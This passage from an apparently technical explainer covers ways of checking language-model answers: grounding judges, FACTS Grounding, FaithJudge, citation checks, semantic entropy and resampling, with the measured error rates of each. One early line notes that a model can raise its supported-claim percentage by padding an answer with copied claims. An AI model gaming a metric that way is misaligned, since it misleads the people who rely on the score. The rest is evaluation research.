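The library answer scores 2 out of 4 if each sentence counts as one claim. But the sentence about the daily fine contains at least three claims: there is a grace period of three days, there is a charge after that, and the charge is 20 cents a day. The sentence about the slot contains two: the front door has a slot, and members can use it at night.

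| How the program splits the answer | Claims | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Three claims about the daily fine | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Two claims about the slot | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Two tools can split the same answer into different claims without either being wrong, but their percentages of supported claims then aren't comparable. A model can also raise its percentage by padding the answer with claims copied from the context.

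The strict alternative is to pass an answer only if $G = 1$. Splitting the answer into more claims doesn't change that verdict if every judgement is right, but it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, will reject an answer made up of 20 supported claims about a third of the time.

### Trained models and prompted judges

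The older way to decide whether a passage supports a claim is to train a small model for that one task, known as entailment or natural language inference. The model reads two texts and scores how well the first supports the second. A well-known example is Vectara's HHEM, which gives a summary a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

Some of these tools compare one sentence of the document with one sentence of the answer at a time. They are likely to reject the claim about the 12-year-old, because supporting it requires both sentences about junior cards. Other tools process longer passages, which helps with that claim, but many can't process a long document all at once.

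The newer method is to give a general language model the context, the answer and instructions. The model can judge one claim at a time or the whole answer at once. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared these two approaches on four sets of summaries that people had already labelled. The table gives some of their results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of grounded summaries passed and the share of ungrounded summaries rejected. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

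| Grader | Type | One claim at a time | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Trained, 110 million parameters | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck (small version) | Trained, 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| MiniCheck (large version) | Trained, 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | Prompted, 8 billion | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.3 | Prompted, 70 billion | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted, size unpublished | 73.0% | 77.4% |

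Splitting helped the three graders that did worst on whole summaries and hurt the three that did best. Two other trained models did slightly worse with splitting. A strong judge can probably use the surrounding sentences to work out what a claim means, and splitting removes them. The claims also came from a separate model, whose mistakes would count against the grader. Splitting may not explain all of the difference, because the prompted judges had different instructions in the two columns and the whole-summary column shows the better of two prompts.

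The small trained models are still useful because one with 110 million parameters can check every answer for very little money. But even GPT-4o was right only about three quarters of the time.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark scores language models by how well their answers stay within a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 prompts, of which 860 are public and 859 private. People wrote each prompt by choosing a document from the web and adding a request that calls for a long answer, such as a summary or a comparison. Each prompt tells the model to use only the document. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. They average 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and run to 32,000. The prompts avoid creative writing, mathematics and questions that need an expert.

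In the process Google DeepMind (2024) outlines, each answer must pass a quality judge and then a grounding judge. The quality judge is needed to catch vague answers, which are easy to ground. When someone asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, for example, "The company faced challenges" is safe but useless. The grounding judge fails an answer if even one claim that needs support lacks it.

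Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the answers. An answer fails the quality test only if all three reject it. For grounding, each judge separately decides which answers pass, and the tested model's score is the average of the three pass rates.

Jacovi and colleagues chose the judges' instructions by testing seven prompts with each judge on about 400 answers that people had labelled. When told to give a single verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded answers and failed 1% of the grounded ones. When told to label every sentence and quote the text that supported it, GPT-4o passed 32% of the ungrounded answers but failed 17% of the grounded ones. With a version that added a double-check, it passed 18% of the ungrounded answers and failed 39% of the grounded ones.

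With the best prompt for each, the three judges passed 32% to 56% of ungrounded answers and failed 5% to 17% of grounded ones. They agreed with the human labels 81% to 87% of the time, but a program that passed every answer would have agreed about 85% of the time, because about 85% of the answers were grounded. The false-pass rates are rough because there were only about 60 ungrounded answers.

The judges' verdicts also differed. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 70.8% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o passed 50.2%, so the two must have disagreed on at least a fifth of them. Their rankings were more consistent, and all three judges put o1-mini and o1-preview in the bottom two places. On average, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher than other models' answers, which is the main reason for using more than one judge.

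The quality test seems to catch few inadequate answers. In a separate trial on 450 answers, the three judges appear to have missed 63% to 81% of the answers that people had labelled inadequate. An answer is disqualified only if all three judges agree, so the combined test can't catch more than the most lenient judge does. Disqualifications lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5%.

### Version 2 and the scores since

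Google DeepMind (2025) launched version 2 on 9 December 2025. The prompts are the same, but Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed their instructions. They tested old and new judges on 320 freshly labelled answers. The two error rates below follow from the precision and recall that they give:

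| Judge model | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old instructions) | 85% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old instructions) | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4o (old instructions) | 71% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new instructions) | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (new instructions) | 32% | 27% |

The new judges clearly pass fewer ungrounded answers. But GPT-4o passed 32% of ungrounded answers in the first trial and 71% in this one, so much of a judge's error rate seems to depend on the answers it grades. Newer models may make subtler mistakes. Again, a program that passed everything would have agreed with people more often (79%) than either new judge did (76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5). However, the answers that the new judges passed were more likely to be grounded than answers overall (86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89% for GPT-5).

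At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score of the 15 models, 74.2%. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came next with 69.9% and 69.6%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. A small preference for their own answers could explain that order. In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 first with 76.17%, two points above the top score at launch, which is about the size of the margin of error on the launch scores.

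The judges' error rates probably vary from model to model, so the rates in the table can't reliably be used to correct these scores. If the same rates applied to every model, one with no ungrounded answers would score about 78%, and one with only ungrounded answers about 42%. GPT-5.2 would then be nearly perfect, but OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, both below that minimum. Disqualified answers might explain part of the discrepancy, but varying error rates are the likelier reason. A score of 76% therefore doesn't mean that 76% of a model's answers are grounded, and a better estimate would need human labels for that model's own answers.

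### FaithBench and FaithJudge

FaithBench is a harder test for the graders. Its 75 articles were chosen because existing detectors disagreed about their summaries. Ten language models summarized each article, and human annotators marked the hallucinations in all 750 summaries. They called a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or had no support, "benign" if it was absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" if they couldn't decide. The sentence about the library's slot would probably count as benign.

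On the summaries that were either unwanted or consistent with the article, most detectors did little better than chance. When judging whole summaries, the open version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 52.6%, and GPT-4o reached 62.5% or 65.9% depending on the prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result, 68.8%. Some of these detectors, including HHEM, had helped select the articles, which puts them at a disadvantage. On RAGTruth, a set of summaries not selected this way, GPT-4o reached 85.1%.

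FaithJudge is meant to make a judge model more accurate by showing it worked examples. Before the judge grades a summary, it reads other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people found, the relevant parts of the article and a label for each. Tamber and colleagues tested this on FaithBench by giving the judge nine labelled summaries and asking about the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%.

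| Label that people gave the summary | FaithJudge passed | FaithJudge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucination | 74 | 322 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |

FaithJudge passed 18.7% of summaries with unwanted hallucinations and failed 13.3% of consistent summaries. A pass is still weak evidence because the set contains so many bad summaries. Of the 250 summaries it passed in these two groups, only 70% were consistent. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations but also wrongly failed slightly more summaries.

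However, FaithJudge needs human labels for other summaries of the same article, so it suits a benchmark that reuses its articles. It can't grade an explanation of the library's rules unless someone has already labeled several other explanations of them. The labels aren't fully reliable either. Annotators often disagreed about benign and questionable cases, and Tamber and colleagues found that some labels were wrong.

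Vectara ran this work and sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Some of the results are unflattering to its own product. The ten models form 45 pairs, and the leaderboard that uses HHEM ordered 16 of those pairs differently from the human labels, while FaithJudge ordered six differently.

### Long documents

Most of these measurements come from fairly short texts. FACTS Grounding allows long documents, but their average length is a few pages, so the error rates of its judges may not hold for a 100-page contract. In a long document, support for a claim could be in more places, and the decisive exception may be far from the rule it modifies, as it would be if the sentence about junior cards were on page 80.

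Vectara's newer leaderboard covers more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and reports more hallucinations in summaries of the longer ones. Its only grader is the commercial version of HHEM. If HHEM also wrongly rejects more summaries when the article is long, part of that trend comes from the check, not the models. Someone would have to label a sample of the long summaries by hand to separate the grader's errors from the models' hallucinations.

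The rates also vary between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had a rate of 3.3%, compared with 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because stronger models draw more conclusions of their own, which the summarising instructions forbid, and HHEM counts even the correct ones as hallucinations. Refusals don't count towards the rate, so Vectara reports separately how often each model answered.

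### Citations

A citation should make the comparison easier by narrowing it to one source. Legal citations are demanding because a court brief may cite a particular page of a judgment to support a statement several sentences long. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models could find faulty legal citations. The models found the easy errors but relied more on whether the source was about the right topic than on whether it supported the statement.

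A prompt that directed the models to the cited page helped them find some of the errors they had missed. It also raised the share of sound citations they rejected by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. These are false fails of the citation, which the paper calls false positives because it counts a detected error as a positive. The models rejected more citations in general, without getting much better at telling good ones from bad.

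This weakness matters most when a system writes its answer first and looks for sources afterwards. A search finds documents about the same topic, so every citation looks plausible, and a judge that matches topics will pass nearly all of them. Even if the source supports the claim, the citation doesn't show that the model used it. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the claim is right, but an auditor who wants to know where the answer came from would need a log of what the model read before writing it.

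### Passes on the wrong source or on part of a claim

A grounding check is reliable only if the context is the right one. A search can return an out-of-date page, the rules of another library with a similar name, or last year's attendance figures for a question about this year. An answer can match such a source perfectly and still be wrong. To catch this, a program has to check the source's date, subject and origin before it compares any claims.

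Partial support is harder to spot because most of the claim is in the source. If the library's page said that a member of staff had heard that the branch might close, the answer "the branch will close" would keep the event but lose the doubt. *FACTWASH* (2026) studied this kind of change in notes that AI systems write for their own later use. A human labeller flagged 20 real notes as likely to mislead a later reader, and a judge model with the same instructions missed 14 of them. The judge wrote in its explanations that a note "accurately captures the core fact". A larger model narrowed the gap but didn't close it. These results come from one set of instructions and two models, so a better prompt might help, such as one with separate questions about the event, who reported it and how certain they were.

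### Correct inferences and judges that abstain

False fails mostly come from claims that follow from the context without appearing in it. The library page implies that a book 45 days late costs an adult $8.40 but doesn't state the amount. To check it, a judge has to subtract the grace period, multiply by 20 cents and compare the result with the limit. One FACTS Grounding prompt limits the judge to straightforward, indisputable evidence and rules out all but trivial outside knowledge. A judge could reasonably reject the $8.40 under that rule. Whoever sets up the check has to decide how many steps of inference an answer may take and give the judge examples of claims that should pass and claims that should fail.

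Judges can also decline to decide. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judge models the same evidence on 293 claims. The reference verdict was clearly supported or refuted for 215 of them, but at least one judge abstained on 139 of those, and at least seven abstained on 26. Those claims may be hard, but the evidence may also have been incomplete or the reference wrong. An abstention should count as no verdict, not as a fail. Five of the judges had technical failures, on up to 22 claims. A validation step that changed some of the verdicts left seven judges with fewer correct verdicts and two with more.

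Measured false-fail rates can also be too high because the reference standard covers only one particular error. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to lead models into particular false claims and then checked whether judges noticed. Sometimes a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the planted claim, which looked like a false alarm. People reviewed 25 of these cases. In 22 the answer contained a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear, so none was a definite false alarm. With a sample that small, the true share of false alarms among such cases could still be as high as about 12%. One of the answers said that recent changes put more emphasis on the balance sheet for operating leases. That is broadly true of US accounting rules, so it was probably an error only in the sense that the source didn't support it.

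## Asking the model again

Running tests, checking a proof and comparing an answer with a source all need material besides the answer, and often there is none. If somebody asks the library's model for the fine on a book 45 days late, the easiest check may be to ask again and see whether the answer changes.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs can give different answers. The check rests on the assumption that a model will keep giving the same answer if it has learned it, and will give a different one each time if it hasn't. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this, which is that a model learns to spread its probability over every answer that seems plausible. Nearly all the probability falls on the right answer if the model has learned it well, and otherwise many answers share it.

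The assumption can fail in both directions. A wrong answer passes if the model repeats it, and a right answer fails if the model gives different answers when asked again. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, saw both with ChatGPT. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong answer when they asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2. On a question about US senators, its original answer was right, but several of the answers it gave when asked again were wrong.

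### Three uses of resamples

The simplest use is voting, where the model answers the question several times and a script submits the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this in 2022 as self-consistency, for problems where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Voting needs no outside check, unlike a system that draws candidates until one passes. However, it doesn't pass or fail the answer it picks unless somebody sets a minimum share of the votes.

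SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, looks for doubtful claims in a longer answer by comparing each sentence of the main answer with a set of resamples. In one version, an entailment model scores how strongly each resample contradicts the sentence, and the average is the sentence's score. If the main answer puts the library's book slot in the front door and most resamples put it somewhere else, that sentence gets a high score, which marks it as doubtful. The resamples serve the same purpose as the source document in a grounding check, but the model under test wrote them.

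Semantic entropy measures how widely the resamples differ in meaning. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) traces it to a 2023 paper by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, and to a 2024 paper in *Nature* that applied it to detecting false claims. A high value means that any single answer to the question may be a guess.

### Computing semantic entropy

"The fine is $8.40" and "You would owe eight dollars and forty cents" have hardly a word in common, so a program that compared the texts would count them as a disagreement. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post from the Oxford research group behind the method, describes how to compare meanings instead:

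1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Work out how probable each answer was under the model, adjusting for its length.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Add up the probabilities in each group.
5. Compute the entropy of the group totals.

In step 3, two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, as the two versions of $8.40 do. "You would owe less than $10" goes in a separate group because it follows from those answers but doesn't entail them. Either an entailment model or a more expensive general language model can make this decision.

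With $p_k$ for the share of the total probability in group $k$, and $K$ groups, the formula is

$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. For these, as *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes, $p_k$ can be the share of the answers that fall in group $k$. This seems to lose very little. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compared the two versions on five sets of questions with Gemma-7B, and their AUROC, the usual score for such detectors, never differed by more than 0.005. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

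Suppose the library's model answers the question about the book 45 days late ten times. Six answers give the correct $8.40, three give $9.00 because they ignore the grace period, and one gives $10. The entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) If all ten answers give $9.00, there is only one group, its share is 1, and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten answers were correct.

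| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

A tie between two answers has a lower entropy than the 6–3–1 split, even though neither answer has a majority. The threshold for passing is a separate decision, and choosing it well requires some questions with known answers.

The program can also group answers incorrectly. OATML describes a case where it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. In another case, it separated answers with a full date from those with only the year, which made consistent answers look uncertain. OATML recommends looking at real examples from the intended use before relying on the method.

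### What voting does to the odds

Suppose each draw has the same chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others, and every wrong draw gives the same wrong answer. With 11 draws, the vote is right if at least six of them are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

A 60% chance per draw becomes about 75%. A 40% chance becomes about 25%, so here voting makes the result worse.

A 40% chance of a right answer is less of a problem when the mistakes differ. If the other 60% splits evenly among six wrong answers, each turns up 10% of the time, and the right answer wins the vote about 79% of the time (breaking ties at random). Voting favours the model's most likely answer, which is more easily the right one when the wrong answers vary.

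These chances apply to one question, not to a benchmark average. A model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest also scores 60%, but voting would not change its score.

When a model answers a hard question several times, its most common answer is often wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites Bahuguna's study of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In that study, voting among a model's repeated answers lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for another.

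Althoubi's own experiment measured how written-out reasoning affects the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so each can be compared with itself. Two sizes of Qwen3 answered the problems in five benchmarks eight times each. Wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, for both models on all five benchmarks. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 38% to 51%.

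That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems where fewer than half the draws were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled, so among the eight models in the study, going from one draw to eight removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 whether or not the models reasoned.

Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes that looked more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain vote count after a correction for the number of comparisons.

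### How often agreement misleads

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, report figures that give both error rates for a simple check that passes an answer only if five draws all agree. They gave 130 prompts to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, which makes 520 cases, and took the most common answer in each:

| | Most common answer right | Most common answer wrong |
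|---|---|---|
| All five draws agreed | 381 | 40 |
| At least one draw differed | 38 | 61 |

The check accepts 40 of the 101 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of about 40%, and rejects 38 of the 419 right ones, a false-fail rate of about 9%. A pass raises the chance that the answer is right from 80.6% to 90.5%. That is useful for a check that needs no answer key, but a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 2.3, about half as much as in the example check in the first section.

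The overall results are also better than they would be for ordinary questions alone, because thirty of the prompts set a rule for the output, such as writing a sentence without digits. For these prompts, the researchers used a program to test each draw against the rule and compared the verdicts, so any disagreement meant that at least one draw had broken the rule. The AUROC was 0.963 on these prompts, 0.680 on school mathematics and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions. Anyone who has such a program can check the answer directly, without asking the model again.

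Arana and colleagues then had the models reason step by step in the cases where the draws had disagreed. Accuracy rose to 92.3%, leaving 40 errors in 520 cases. This equals the number of unanimous errors, as one would expect, because the unanimous cases were not rerun. Part of the gain may come from the step-by-step instruction rather than from choosing the right cases. Applying that instruction to every prompt reportedly gave 100% accuracy, which is hard to believe when GPT-4o-mini had started at 60% on the multiple-choice questions.

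### Errors the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study the errors that resampling misses. They first take the model's answer at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. If that answer is wrong, they draw 15 more with some randomness. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing, judged by whether they entail each other, and inconsistent otherwise.

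They tested four kinds of detector on answers from four models, with questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). The ranges below are AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set:

| Detector | What it uses | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Average log-probability of the words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
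| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten resamples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Trained probe | The model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy goes from one of the best detectors to the worst on repeated errors, partly because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. Some right answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than the errors, which is how AUROC can fall below 0.5. The other detectors' results are more surprising, because the definition doesn't guarantee that they will do worse. The probe loses accuracy even though it is trained on labelled examples, so repeated errors seem to resemble right answers inside the model as well.

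Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A resampling check would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a small model makes 800 inconsistent errors and 200 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 200 of each, the share that resampling could catch falls from 80% to 50%. The study used short factual questions and models from 2024, so the trend may not hold for other tasks or current models.

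The way developers train models may be one cause. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked models each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, ten times. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers were grouped as having the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero whether the answer was right or wrong. In a comparison on fewer questions, this happened on 28.5% of them for the finished version of Qwen3-14B but on only 1.0% for the base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and suit people's preferences.

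The size of the effect varies a lot between models. The same figure was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. It also depends on the grouping method. Comparing word pairs gave the 40%, and a method based on text similarity gave 79%, though the second method may be merging some answers that differ.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". They also found that models often change their answers when the prompt changes, with over 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as the medical test Med-HALT. An answer that looks stable under one wording may be much less stable under another.

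### Rewording the question

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes methods that repeat a question from methods that paraphrase it. SAC3, a paraphrasing method, has a language model write ten versions of the question, uses a second prompt to remove any whose meaning has changed, and has the model under test answer the rest.

In one example, a model repeatedly gives the false answer that 3691 is not prime because 7 and 13 divide it. When asked "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", it answers yes. Rewording a question can turn a "no" into a "yes" without any change in meaning, so SAC3 compares question-answer pairs rather than answers alone.

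Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.994 on 500 questions about prime numbers, compared with 0.659 for repeating the same question. But every number in the set was prime, and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves. A model that answered "yes" to every paraphrase would get a perfect score without being able to recognise a prime. The results on two sets of general questions are more informative because the wrong answers came from a model. The AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.813 on one set and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the other.

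Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, separate the effect of rewording from the effect of better grouping. They drew eight answers to each of three paraphrases. Their grouping method first merges identical answers, then similar ones, then answers that an entailment model links, and finally reconsiders the borderline cases. The table gives AUROC:

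| Questions and model | Plain semantic entropy | Rewording only | Better grouping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with its source text, Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with its source text, Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD without the text, Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD without the text, Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
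| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

On its own, rewording the questions helped in three rows and hurt in three, while better grouping helped in all six. Once the grouping was good, rewording added about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B when it had no source text, and made little difference or did slight harm elsewhere. One possible reason is that reworded questions lead to differently worded answers, which a weak grouping method counts as different meanings. So it makes sense to fix the grouping before adding paraphrases.

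Rewording the question can catch a mistake that depends on its wording, but it does little to catch a wrong answer that the model gives to every version.

### Asking a different model

A different model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also trained a second probe on the internal activity of another model as it processed the first model's answer. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This method needs only one pass through the second model, but it requires labelled answers for training and access to both models' internals.

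A method that uses only the models' answers has to draw them from both models, which gets expensive if the second one is large. Xue and colleagues therefore ask the second model only when the first is in doubt:

1. The first model answers ten times, and an entailment model measures how far the answers disagree.
2. If the disagreement is below a lower threshold, the answer passes.
3. If it is above an upper threshold, the answer fails.
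4. In between, the second model answers ten times, and the verdict depends on how well the two sets of answers match.

Asking a second model, Llama-3-70B, about every question raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Keeping 95% of that gain still required asking it about 72% to 86.5% of the questions, while keeping 70% required asking it about 40% to 49%. A second model weaker than the first could also help, though it helped most when it was used in only some of the cases.

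Under step 2, the answers on which the first model agrees with itself most closely never reach the second model, and these include the self-consistent errors. The scheme therefore saves money by skipping the second model where it could help most. A simple precaution would be to send it a random sample of the unanimous answers as well, to estimate how many errors are getting through.

Better analysis of the first model's answers is unlikely to make up for this. To estimate the best possible result, Xue and colleagues trained a neural network to predict errors from all the comparisons among the resampled answers. The best existing methods already performed nearly as well.

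The second model also has to know something about the subject. When Zhang and colleagues asked two small open models about US senators, both often declined to answer. Checking against the second model's answers alone caught 21.0% of the wrong answers with one of these models and 45.6% with the other, while asking the first model reworded versions of the question caught 97.0%.

### Combining scores at a fixed false-fail rate

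The best way to score a set of resamples depends on the model and the questions. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) combines five scores in a way that limits false fails, using a calibration set of about 1,000 questions that the model answers reliably.

For a new question, the program works out how unusual each score would be among the calibration questions. If $n$ of them have a score at least as high, the score's p-value is $(1+n)/1001$. The program then sorts the five p-values from smallest to largest and fails the answer if any of them is below its own limit. For a false-fail rate of 10%, leaving out a small safety margin, the limit for the $j$-th smallest is

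$$\frac{0.10}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15}\times\frac{j}{5}$$

A single score with a p-value below about 0.9% is enough to fail an answer, and so are five scores with p-values all below about 4.4%. The limits are this strict because five scores give five chances of a false alarm.

The combination had an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score and 0.872 for a simple vote among the scores. It caught 72% to 90% of the bad cases across three sets of questions and four models, with false fails held at 10%, for a false-pass rate of 10% to 28%.

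However, the definition of a bad case makes the method look better than it is. On most of the question sets, a question counted as good only if at least 18 of 20 draws roughly matched the reference answer. A question with 15 right draws counted as bad, even though a vote would have got it right. Many bad cases were therefore questions on which the model's answers varied, and resampling catches those most easily. The guarantee also covers only false fails. All five scores come from the same draws, so none of them would flag ten identical wrong answers.

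### Temperature, number of draws and cost

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice of word. Near zero, the model gives almost the same text every time, so agreement between its answers is not evidence that they are correct. If the temperature is too high, the model gets things wrong that it would normally get right. Tong and colleagues tried several settings and got the best results at 0.8.

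Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. In Liu's experiment, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 62% at a temperature of 0.3, 40% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. Drawing ten answers instead of three lowered the share only from 46% to 40%.

The number of draws also affects how strict a rule is. Suppose the model gives the right answer 90% of the time. A rule that requires every draw to give that answer rejects it 41% of the time with five draws and 65% of the time with ten, so the threshold should be reset when the number of draws increases. With few draws the measure is coarse, since five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes.

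The studies in this section drew five to 24 samples per question at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0, which is one reason not to compare their error rates directly. OATML considers about five samples enough for semantic entropy, and Zhang and colleagues found that two to four paraphrases gave most of the benefit.

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer, because the model has to generate extra answers and a program has to compare them. Five answers form ten pairs and ten answers form 45, although the program can skip many pairs by comparing each new answer with one member of each group. The wait can grow much less than the computing, because the model can generate the answers at the same time. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured about 40% more time for five additional answers on one processor in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning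 Consistency for Hallucination Detection*.

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* describes an option that uses less compute, which is to train a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single run. The probe has the same limitation, since it learns to predict how much the answers would vary, not whether they are right.

### Questions with several right answers

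Some questions have more than one right answer. If someone asks which document proves their address, the model might suggest a gas bill, a bank statement or a lease. Ten resamples could give ten different correct answers, with an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten draws. A voting system would submit whichever document came up most often, but a check with an entropy threshold would reject them all.

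Asking again works better with narrow questions. "Does the library accept a gas bill as proof of address?" has one right answer, so if the model's answers disagree, at least one is wrong. The 2024 version of semantic entropy applies this to longer texts. According to OATML, it extracts the claims from a paragraph, writes questions that each claim could answer, and has the model answer them. The extra questions require more computation, and a badly written one can make a sound claim look doubtful.

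Vague questions cause a similar problem. If the library charges different fines for books and films, the model may give different answers to "What is the late fee?" because it interprets the question differently. Failing the answer would be misleading, because the useful response is to ask which item the person means.

### The same answer for different reasons

Final answers can also agree when the reasoning behind them differs. Wang, Su and colleagues give the example of a question about the headquarters of a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of a reasoning model's four answers were New York, but one reached it through Smith Barney, another through an advertising agency, and the third through Procter & Gamble and then a company called "Smith & Nance". Comparing the final answers would show a clear majority, even though the model evidently couldn't identify the company.

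Their method, RACE, compares the reasoning as well. Long reasoning contains false starts and repetition, so a small model first reduces it to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how strongly the steps in the main answer's reasoning conflict with the reasoning in the resamples
- how much the final answers vary
- how poorly the main reasoning predicts the answers in the resamples
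- what share of the names in the original reasoning disappeared from the shortened version

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, RACE had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 across seven reasoning models. This was a modest gain over the best methods that used only the answers, which scored 0.74 to 0.78. Comparing the full, unedited reasoning gave only 0.54 to 0.66. On SQuAD questions with the model QwQ-32B, plain semantic entropy scored higher than RACE, 0.80 to 0.77.

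Two draws can reason differently and both be correct. One might work out the $8.40 fine by subtracting the grace period first, and another by charging for all 45 days and taking off 60 cents. Getting the same number by two different methods is better evidence than getting it twice by the same method. A check on the reasoning should therefore look for steps that contradict each other, such as two different founders or two different grace periods, rather than steps that merely differ.

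## Arranging checks: routing, gating and how errors add up

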